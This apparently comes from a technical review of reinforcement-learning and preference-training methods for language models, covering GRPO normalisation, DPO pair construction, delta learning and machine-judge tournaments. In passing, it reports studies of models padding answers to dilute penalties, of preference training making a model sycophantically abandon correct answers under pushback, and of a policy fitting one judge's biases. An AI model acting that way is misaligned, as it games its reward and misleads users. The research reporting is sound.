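Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's average reward leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged, because it is equivalent to subtracting the average reward of the other $G-1$ answers and multiplying the result by $(G-1)/G$. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry reward model adds to each prompt's scores.

The division, however, also removes each prompt's scale. The health-service developer values a correct dose 100 times as much as a better greeting, but if the policy writes one good and one bad answer to each prompt, GRPO gives both good answers an advantage of +1. The formula therefore implies, though no experiment is cited here, that GRPO's advantages don't reflect which prompt matters more, even when the cardinal rewards are perfectly accurate. The developer would have to restore the difference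 in importance, for instance by multiplying each prompt's advantages by a chosen weight.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed leaving out the division, in a variant called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). For binary rewards, the factor in front of $\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}$ then becomes $p(1-p)$ instead of its square root. For a group of 8:

| Correct answers | Factor with division | Factor without division | Ratio |
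|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The factor is largest for an even split in both versions, but the division raises the relative weight of very easy and very hard problems, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on Big-Math, the division increases these problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

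The two versions also optimize different objectives. Training without the division raises the average success rate $q$, while training with the division and large groups raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$, a function that is steepest near 0 and 1. With the division, an improvement from 1% to 11%, or from 89% to 99%, on one problem therefore counts about 2.4 times as much as an improvement from 50% to 60% on another.

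Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. If every problem is worth the same, the version without division optimizes the right objective. But extra weight on rarely solved problems may help a policy make progress on them. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial problems, each represented by a single adjustable number, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulation leaves out any transfer between problems. In a real network, problems share parameters, so progress on easier ones could also help with the hard ones.

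Dr. GRPO also changes how the length of an answer affects training. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by writing more. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every answer. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both ways, the answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of that change alone.

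Leaving out the division also has practical drawbacks. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one answer is correct, the advantages shrink nearly threefold for groups of 8 and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. A learning rate that suits one version may therefore not suit the other. With a learned reward model, the scale of the scores matters again, and a developer has to trust that a gap of 1 means the same thing on every prompt, although comparisons alone give little assurance that it does.

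A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. Suppose a batch has two prompts, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first and 0.51 and 0.49 on the second. Subtracting each prompt's average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives advantages of ±1.41 and ±0.035. The gap on the first prompt is still forty times the gap on the second, and multiplying every reward by the same positive constant still leaves the advantages unchanged.

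Some methods normalise more finely than GRPO. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses a preference model that scores answers on several dimensions. It standardises each dimension within the group before taking a weighted sum, so that the weights, which depend on the prompt, determine how much each dimension counts, rather than the scale of its scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, after a correction for length. GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size won 41.9%. The methods also differ in their reward models and in how they adjust the weights and the penalty during training, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the normalisation.

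## Training reasoning directly on preference pairs

Everything a policy learns from DPO comes from its preference pairs, so the way a developer makes them matters a great deal.

### Making the pairs

If a problem has a known answer, a verifier can replace an annotator. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and about 7,500 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program checked each final number against the answer key. The team then made about ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. After a round of training, the updated model wrote new solutions and the process repeated.

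On harder problems, a model may never find a correct solution. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, sampled 20 attempts from a cheap model, moved on to stronger models if all 20 failed, and as a last resort gave the model the answer. They also discarded code with syntax errors, because these would have let the policy distinguish good answers from bad ones by surface features. Their dataset, UltraInteract, contains about 220,000 pairs on mathematics, programming and logic.

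When there is no answer key, a language model can judge the answers. For Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-4o scored answers written by several strong models. In each pair, the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer was the rejected one. This cost about $10,000. A judge model also has biases, such as giving lower scores to answers that backtrack.

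A cheaper method labels preference pairs without judging the individual answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from two models in the same family and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. GPT-4o's judgments matched 80.5% of these labels.

### How the loss can fall while the correct solution becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on how far the policy has moved towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives a correct solution a log-probability of −50 and an incorrect one −55. Two policies can then reach the same loss in very different ways (here with $\beta = 0.1$):

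| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −50 | −55 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −40 | −75 | 0.05 |
| Policy B | −60 | −95 | 0.05 |

Both policies have widened the gap by 30, but policy B is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference to write the correct solution, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability lost by the two solutions has gone to other answers, and the training loss does not constrain which ones.

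Yuan and colleagues argue that falling likelihoods do more harm in reasoning than in conversation, because the probability that a preferred answer loses is more likely to go to a wrong one. If the prompt asks for a birthday greeting, many other answers will be fine. If it asks for the number of divisors of 360, the probability may go to another solution that reaches 24, but there are far more ways to get the problem wrong.

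The update itself explains how this can happen. DPO moves the weights along $s_w - s_l$, the difference between the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected answers. After a small step of size $\eta$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by about

$$\eta\,\big(\|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l\big)$$

This is negative if the two gradients overlap strongly and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. A strong overlap is plausible because solutions to the same problem often share most of their steps. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers tends to shrink their gradients, which should make a negative value more likely. Pang and colleagues observed that the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during DPO, especially when the policy had already been fine-tuned on them.

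### Remedies from 2024

Yuan and colleagues compared DPO with two methods that also take account of each answer's own reward. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) treats each answer as desirable or undesirable, without pairing it with another. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses pairs, but its loss depends on the level of each reward as well as on the difference. The team applied all three to its Eurus models and averaged the results over 12 tests, mostly of reasoning:

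| Training | Eurus 7B | Eurus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.5 | 57.1 |
| Then DPO | 44.5 | failed |
| Then KTO | 48.8 | 58.4 |
| Then NCA | 48.1 | 59.0 |

DPO reduced the smaller model's score on LeetCode programming problems from 20.0 to 8.3 but improved the model's ability to solve problems over several turns. With the larger model, the rewards fell without limit and the run failed. In the 7B runs, the rewards of the chosen answers fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under KTO and NCA. This fits the explanation above, but the three methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

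Pang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. If the correct solution in the table above has 100 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, policy A's loss becomes 0.45 and policy B's becomes 0.65, so training now favours policy A.

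On GSM8K, the original model solved 55.6% of the test problems. One round of plain DPO raised this to 61.8%, so a falling likelihood does not always make a policy worse. One round on the same pairs with the extra term reached 73.1%. Imitating only the correct solutions gave 65.2%, perhaps because it also made the incorrect solutions more likely. A second round with the extra term, using new pairs, reached 78.0%, and further rounds reached 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round helped less than a second round, giving 74.8%.

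Yuan and colleagues applied a similar idea to reward models. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry loss that push the scores of correct solutions above zero and those of incorrect ones below it. These terms also make zero a common reference point across prompts, which comparisons alone do not provide. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section rose from 77.5% to 87.0%.

The likelihood term is still used. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that it worked better than plain DPO, though for reducing sycophancy rather than for reasoning. A better loss cannot make up for pairs that contain little about reasoning. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with DPO on five existing preference datasets. Scores on three reasoning benchmarks changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points, while scores on a truthfulness test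 improved by up to 7.3 points.

### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Training a model to imitate examples helps only if the examples are better than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues propose that training on preference pairs can improve a model beyond the quality of either answer, provided the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some useful respect. They call this the *delta learning hypothesis*, the delta being the gap in quality between the two answers.

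The simplest test uses the number of bold headings as the measure of quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1. That model had learned to write more headings but not when to stop, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the number from 5.9 to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to 5.9.

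Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Think of each classifier as an arrow. The smaller the angle between its arrow and the correct one, the more accurate the classifier. Preference training moves the student along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. In this constructed example, the correct arrow is (1, 0, 0):

| Classifier | Arrow | Accuracy |
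|---|---|---|
| Student | (0.90, 0.44, 0) | 85.6% |
| Better teacher | (0.50, 0, 0.87) | 66.7% |
| Worse teacher | (0.30, 0, 0.95) | 59.7% |
| Student plus better teacher | (1.40, 0.44, 0.87) | 80.7% |
| Student plus the teachers' difference | (1.10, 0.44, −0.09) | 87.8% |

Moving the model towards the better of two teachers also brings in that teacher's large error. Subtracting the worse teacher removes most of this error, because both teachers make it, and leaves a small change in the right direction.

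This works because the difference between the teachers has no component along the second coordinate, which is the direction of the student's own error. A component above about 0.1 in that direction would make the student worse. The theorem relies on a space with many dimensions, where unrelated errors rarely line up. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be related. The proof therefore shows how delta learning can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

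In a full-scale test, Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs in which the preferred answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original pairs judged by GPT-4o.

GSM8K gives clearer evidence than the MATH benchmark that a student can outperform its teachers. On GSM8K, the student initially solved 76.0% of the problems, while two small Llama models solved 75.7% and 44.4%. After training on pairs from those two models, the student solved 81.5%. On MATH, it improved from 31.2% to 42.6%, but the larger Qwen model scored 63.1%.

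Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average quality gap between paired answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse, and the likelihood it gave to both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than the student's own, lowering their likelihood suppresses good behaviour.

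### How Olmo 3 used delta learning

Few developers of open reasoning models had used preference training to improve reasoning before *Olmo 3*. For its Think models, which write long chains of reasoning, the team built preference pairs in which the preferred answer came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A development version of the 7B Think model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further fine-tuning on the larger Qwen model's answers lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, still below the larger Qwen model's own average of 83.2. The 7B model could therefore learn from the contrast between better and worse answers after imitating the better ones had stopped helping.

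The next table gives scores after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR, in that order. During RLVR, programs checked mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a language model scored general chat. The Instruct version answers without long reasoning.

| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.1 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 |
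| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 / 74.6 / 71.6 | 73.5 / 76.0 / 76.8 | 6.7 / 23.5 / 44.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 72.5 | 7.2 / 20.4 / 32.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 / 60.6 / 66.5 | 70.5 / 74.5 / 76.0 | 18.0 / 28.4 / 32.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.5 | 20.0 / 18.8 / 29.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 89.0 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 |

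For the Think models, DPO produced most of the gain in programming, and RLVR produced all of the gain in following precise instructions. The Instruct model started much lower and gained a lot from both stages. Differences of less than a point mean little, because repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on AIME 2024 and 0.9 on IFEval.

RLVR also had more room to improve the model with further training. When the team extended the 32B Think model's RLVR run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and had not clearly levelled off. With DPO, the team found it important to stop early.

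Preference pairs that help one model may help another less. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's Think pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. At first, the model was less accurate after DPO than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The mechanism that spreads work evenly across the subnetworks was changing which one was the main subnetwork for 54% of tokens. With that mechanism turned off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, a more modest result than Olmo 3's.

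### DPO and RLVR from the same starting point

The stage results cannot show which method is better, because RLVR always came second. *Olmo 3* also reports what happened when the team applied each method directly to the fine-tuned 7B Think model:

| Training after fine-tuning | Average of ten | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 77.9 |
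| DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| RLVR | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 82.3 |

DPO scored slightly higher than RLVR on average, and DPO followed by RLVR scored highest. RLVR added 1.8 points directly after fine-tuning and 1.4 points after DPO. By this measure, DPO raised the score RLVR started from but did not increase how much RLVR added.

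DPO also raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. The policy could therefore solve more problems than before, not just solve the same ones more consistently.

The comparison uses the same starting model for both methods but does not control for data, computation or help from other models. DPO trained on answers from a much stronger Qwen model, while RLVR used only scores for the policy's own answers. Each result also comes from a single run. In tool-use experiments by Truong and colleagues, where DPO used pairs made from the policy's own attempts, a GRPO-based method did better than DPO. Much of DPO's success in Olmo 3 may come from the model that wrote the chosen answers.

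### What the policy learns when the labels are reversed

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026) tested how much of the benefit depends on correct answers. They trained Nemotron-8B on two sets of pairs. In the first, correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions were preferred to incorrect ones. In the second, solutions from the 7-billion-parameter s1 model were preferred to those from its 3-billion-parameter version, and none were checked for correctness. Nemotron-8B scored 50.8% on AIME 2025 before this training and the two s1 models score only 20.6% and 5.6%, yet both sets improved its mathematics by similar amounts. Training it to imitate the larger s1 model made it worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between the two models' solutions.

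Next, the team took solutions to 3,500 problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and varied whether the preferred and rejected solutions were correct. All four combinations, including preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones, raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, and preferring one incorrect solution to another worked worst.

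Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the final answer. That could explain the gains from pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. It explains the gain from reversed pairs poorly, because incorrect solutions usually contain worse reasoning too.

Swapping the labels turns $s_w - s_l$ into $s_l - s_w$, so the first update points in the opposite direction. If the runs with original and swapped labels used the same pairs, a small step that helps in one should hurt in the other. When both runs improve, part of the gain probably comes from something that does not depend on the labels, such as a change in the length or style of the answers. Qwen's gains in mathematics from random rewards may have a similar explanation.

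The choice of checkpoint may also have contributed. The team kept the best-performing version of each model from shortly before training converged. If it used the same benchmarks to choose, even a run that drifted at random would tend to finish above its starting point. A small bias matters here because the best and worst combinations differ by only 1.1 points in mathematics and 0.6 in science and engineering.

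Labels matter much more when the two answers come from models of very different ability. Training on Olmo 3's Instruct pairs gave 57.7% accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the labels favored the large Qwen model's answers, and 39.3% when they were reversed to favor the small model's. Geng and colleagues found a milder effect with two Llama models, where the original labels raised the average score by 0.4 points and reversed labels lowered it by 0.7.

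Lee and colleagues also looked for the most useful pairs. A language model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on all 16,500 pairs gave a score of 60% on hard mathematics. Training on only the 5,000 pairs whose two solutions had the largest rating gap in any one aspect came within 0.65 points of that. The natural control is a random set of 5,000 pairs, because extra data may have stopped helping before 16,500.

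Selecting pairs by step coherence gave the most consistent results. But 87% of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence were also among the top 1,000 for overall strategy coherence, so the experiment can hardly separate the effects of the two criteria.

Increasing the gap between the models improved results in science and programming but had little effect on results in mathematics, the subject of the training problems. A developer who tests only on mathematics could miss most of the benefit.

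### Unwanted differences between the two models

Preference pairs made from two models' responses contain every consistent difference between the models, including ones the developer never considered, so training on them can have side effects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found one in the 7B Instruct version of Olmo 3. They asked it 1,000 MMLU questions it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that experts disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR.

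The pairs that contrast the two Qwen models appear to be the main cause. Training on them alone raised the sycophancy rate more than training on the full set did, while training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge raised it to 21.1%. The larger Qwen model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%, so the policy became more sycophantic than either teacher, just as the model trained to prefer three headings over two went on to write 81. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate.

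Reading the data would not have revealed this sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs involve a multi-turn conversation, and the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the sycophancy, and six other contrastive losses, including KTO, produced at least as much of it as DPO. Reversing the pairs cut the rate to 0.6% but also caused the large drop in MMLU accuracy.

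Before DPO, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer. DPO changed how easily it gave in to vaguer objections.

The source of the answers made a clear difference. Tülu 3's original pairs, which a judge selected from many models' answers, lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which a developer can measure before generating pairs.

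## Scoring or comparing answers that no program can check

Suppose a traveller leaves Beijing at 18:30, must reach Tianjin by 22:00, and wants a cheap journey with few changes because of heavy luggage. A program can check the arrival time, but not whether a direct train is worth the higher fare. It can check even less of a research report. For such tasks, developers often use a *machine judge*, a language model that reads the policy's answers and either scores or compares them.

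### Rubrics and the two ways to use a judge

Developers usually give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the task. In *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each request before training began. One user asked for a research methodology on poor sanitation in South African low-cost housing. The rubric's critical criteria included a sampling strategy and reasons for the chosen methods, while measurable definitions of terms such as "livelihoods" were important but not critical.

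In *pointwise scoring*, the judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a number, either for the whole rubric or for each criterion. Yang and colleagues gave critical criteria a weight of 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1. An answer that scores 8 out of 10 on a critical criterion, 6 on an important one and 9 on an optional one therefore gets (3 × 8 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 9) / 6 = 7.5.

In *pairwise judging*, the judge compares two answers using the same rubric and picks the better one. GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so the developer has to convert the verdicts into numbers, such as the share of comparisons each answer wins. Scoring eight answers individually takes 8 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 28.

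### Noise when the answers are nearly equal

As a policy improves, its answers to the same request become more alike. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how a judge's scores then fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. To see how much of the remaining spread reflected differences between the answers, they had the judge score the same group several times. In their example, repeated scores of a single answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers.

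Noise of that size causes many mistakes. Suppose two travel plans deserve 0.86 and 0.83, and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The noise in the difference is $0.03\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.042, so the probability that the worse plan gets the higher score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.03}{0.042}\right) \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since GRPO gives two answers advantages of +1 and −1 however close their scores are, the policy gets a full-sized push towards the worse plan in about 24% of such pairs.

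In a larger group, the share of the variance in the advantages that comes from noise is about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

This is one half when the noise is as large as the true spread in quality. Zhang and colleagues' example may be worse, because the spread they measured between answers already includes noise. If the noise accounts for all of it, the answers hardly differ in quality. But this is a single example, so we can't infer from it how often the problem occurs.

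GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives noisy groups, whose answers barely differ, as much influence as the others. Leaving out the division would reduce their influence. The division does not make any one group less reliable, because it enlarges the signal and the noise equally.

The developer could also ask for several scores and average them. Six independent scores per plan would cut the 24% to about 4%. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as scoring long plans too high. Averaging also requires some randomness in the judge, since a judge that always picks its most probable output will normally repeat its first score.

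### Ranking answers by tournament

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, replaced scores with rankings. Their judge, Qwen3-Max, reads two attempts side by side, including the reasoning and the use of tools such as map searches, and scores each. It then scores them again in the reverse order, and the attempt with the higher total wins.

Comparing every pair takes much more computation as groups grow, from 28 comparisons for 8 plans to 120 for 16. The team therefore tested five tournament designs on travel planning, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and groups of 8. The last column gives the trained model's win rate, excluding ties, against reference plans from strong proprietary models. The win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4%.

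| Design | How plans meet | Comparisons for 8 plans | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | every plan meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knockout | preliminary matches set the bracket, then losers drop out | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | random bracket, plans drop out after two defeats | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | three rounds between plans with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
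| Anchor | every plan meets the same one | 7 | 27.8% |

In an unseeded knockout, the two best of eight plans have a 43% chance of landing in the same half of the bracket. The best plan then eliminates the second-best before the final, so the second-best finishes third at best. To prevent this, the seeded design first compares each of seven plans with the eighth, which the policy writes by always choosing its most probable next token. The results give a provisional ranking, and the first round pairs the top plan with the bottom one, the second with the seventh, and so on.

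The seeded knockout did about as well as the round robin, using half as many comparisons. The test had only 250 requests, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, which makes it hard to tell the top three designs apart.

Each tournament design turns the final ranks into evenly spaced rewards, which GRPO standardises. In a group of eight, the top-ranked plan always gets an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom-ranked plan −1.53, even if all eight are equally good and the ranking is pure chance. Standardised scores have the same problem when answers are equally good. Tournaments can help only if the judge orders answers correctly more often by comparing them than by scoring them separately.

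The main experiments used the seeded knockout with groups of 16 for travel and writing, and groups of 8 for research. GRPO and GSPO, a related algorithm, used pointwise scores from the same judge.

| Training | Travel, win rate | Research, win rate | Valid research reports | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
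| GSPO with scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

The research win rates count only valid reports. The GRPO model completed 17 of the 100 research tasks, mostly because it ran out of context, the amount of text it can process at once. So its 25.2% win rate is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other 83. The difference in completed reports is large, and matters more to a user than the win rate does.

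It is unclear how much of this came from comparing answers, because the judge was given only the final answer when scoring for GRPO and GSPO, but was also given the reasoning and tool calls in ArenaRL. This let it penalise wasteful searches, which may have helped the policy finish its reports. The judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluators. The machine evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that the policy only learned one judge's preferences, but does not separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of giving the judge more information.

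### Scores, pairs and tournaments under the same judge

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search the web and write long answers, with eight answers per request. Every method used the same training data, rubrics, number of steps and judge (a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model). The methods differed only in what the judge was asked and how its verdicts were converted into rewards.

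In their basic tournament, the judge picks the better answer from each pair, and each win earns a point. Winners advance until one answer is left. The team then shuffles the answers and repeats the tournament. With three repeats, an answer that wins all its matches collects 9 points. The team rescales the points so that the best answer in the group gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0. In a second version, the judge reads four answers together and advances two.

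The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after one and two epochs (passes through the training data). The numbers of judge calls for criterion scores are calculated from eight answers and five to seven criteria.

| Reward | Judge calls per request | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Weighted criterion scores | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
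| Criterion scores with GDPO | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Pair tournament, 1 repeat | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Pair tournament, 2 repeats | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Pair tournament, 3 repeats | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Pair tournament, 4 repeats | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Pair tournament, 8 repeats | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Groups of four, 8 repeats | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The untrained model scored 32.1. After one epoch, the best scoring method trailed pairwise win rates by 3.5 points and the best tournament by 9.5. After two epochs, GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately before combining them, had caught up with pairwise win rates. The other scoring methods stayed far behind, so part of the apparent weakness of scores comes from how developers combine them.

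The tournaments' lead over pairwise win rates shrinks to about one point if we average all the settings instead of picking the best one afterwards. Yang and colleagues tried ten settings, counting the four settings of the four-answer version that the table omits, and these averaged 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, but going from three repeats to four lowered the pair tournament's score by 6 points after one epoch and raised it by 7 after two. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences between runs could easily explain swings of this size.

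The team also tested Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. With criterion scores it reached 37.0 and then 37.5, below ordinary GRPO both times. If inflated noise were the main problem with scores, removing the division should have helped. The result is not decisive, because removing the division also makes the advantages smaller. Since the learning rate was unchanged, the policy may have learned more slowly.

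All the scores above come from the judge that also supplied the training rewards, so Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, evaluate the models from the end of the first epoch. In this evaluation, pairwise training scored 35.5, the best of the scoring methods 33.5, and the tournaments between 38.6 and 43.1. The advantage of comparing answers therefore did not depend on using the same judge for training and evaluation, although both judges belong to the Qwen family and may have similar biases.

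The scoring methods also ranked differently under the second judge. The model trained with GRPO on weighted criterion scores had the highest score among them under the first judge, 42.8, but its score under the second was 24.2, the lowest of any trained model. Much of its earlier score seems to have reflected the first judge's preferences. On a separate set of health questions, the differences were small. Scoring methods reached 48.2 to 50.6, comparing all pairs reached 51.7, and tournaments reached 51.1 to 52.5.

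Comparing answers also took much longer than scoring them. Training for one epoch took 11 hours on average with scores, 68 with the three-repeat tournament and 89 with all pairs. At that rate, two epochs of GDPO would take less than 25 hours and reach 50.7, while the tournament reached 52.3 in 68 hours. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time might therefore do nearly as well with carefully combined scores.

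### When every answer loses

The comparisons so far were between the policy's own answers. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the policy's answer with a report written by a stronger model, and this caused a different failure.

The team was training open models to write research reports and first tried pointwise scoring, in which the judge marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. About half of the total scores were close to the maximum. The team then had the judge compare each report with the reference and record a win, tie or loss. The policy's early reports were worse than the reference, so nearly all of them lost. Both methods leave GRPO with groups of equal rewards, which provide no training signal.

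The final method combines comparing and scoring. The judge reads both reports together but scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If $c$ is the weighted average for the policy's report and $f$ the one for the reference, the result is $c/(c+f)$, which the team converts into five reward levels:

| $c/(c+f)$ | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
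| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| below 0.425 | 0 |

Suppose the judge gives the reference 8.0 and two of the policy's reports 7.2 and 6.4. A plain comparison would count both reports as losses. Here their ratios are 0.474 and 0.444, so they earn rewards of 0.5 and 0.25, and the policy can learn from the difference. Because the rewards come in levels, small fluctuations in the judge's scores don't change them, except near a boundary, where a tiny change can move the reward by 0.25.

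Xie and colleagues added a check on a report's citations, the one part that can be compared with the outside world. A smaller model opens the cited web pages and decides whether they support the report's claims. If $s$ is the reward from the table and $v$ is the share of citations judged to support the claims, leaving out unclear cases, the final reward is $0.75\,s + 0.25\,s\,v$. For example, a report with $s = 0.5$ and $v = 0.8$ gets 0.475. If $s = 0$, the final reward is 0 regardless of the citations.

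Reinforcement learning with this reward clearly improved the 35-billion-parameter model's reports. The finished model scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's research agent. The team does not report full training runs with the two rejected rewards, so we know the combined method works but not how much better it is than either of those.

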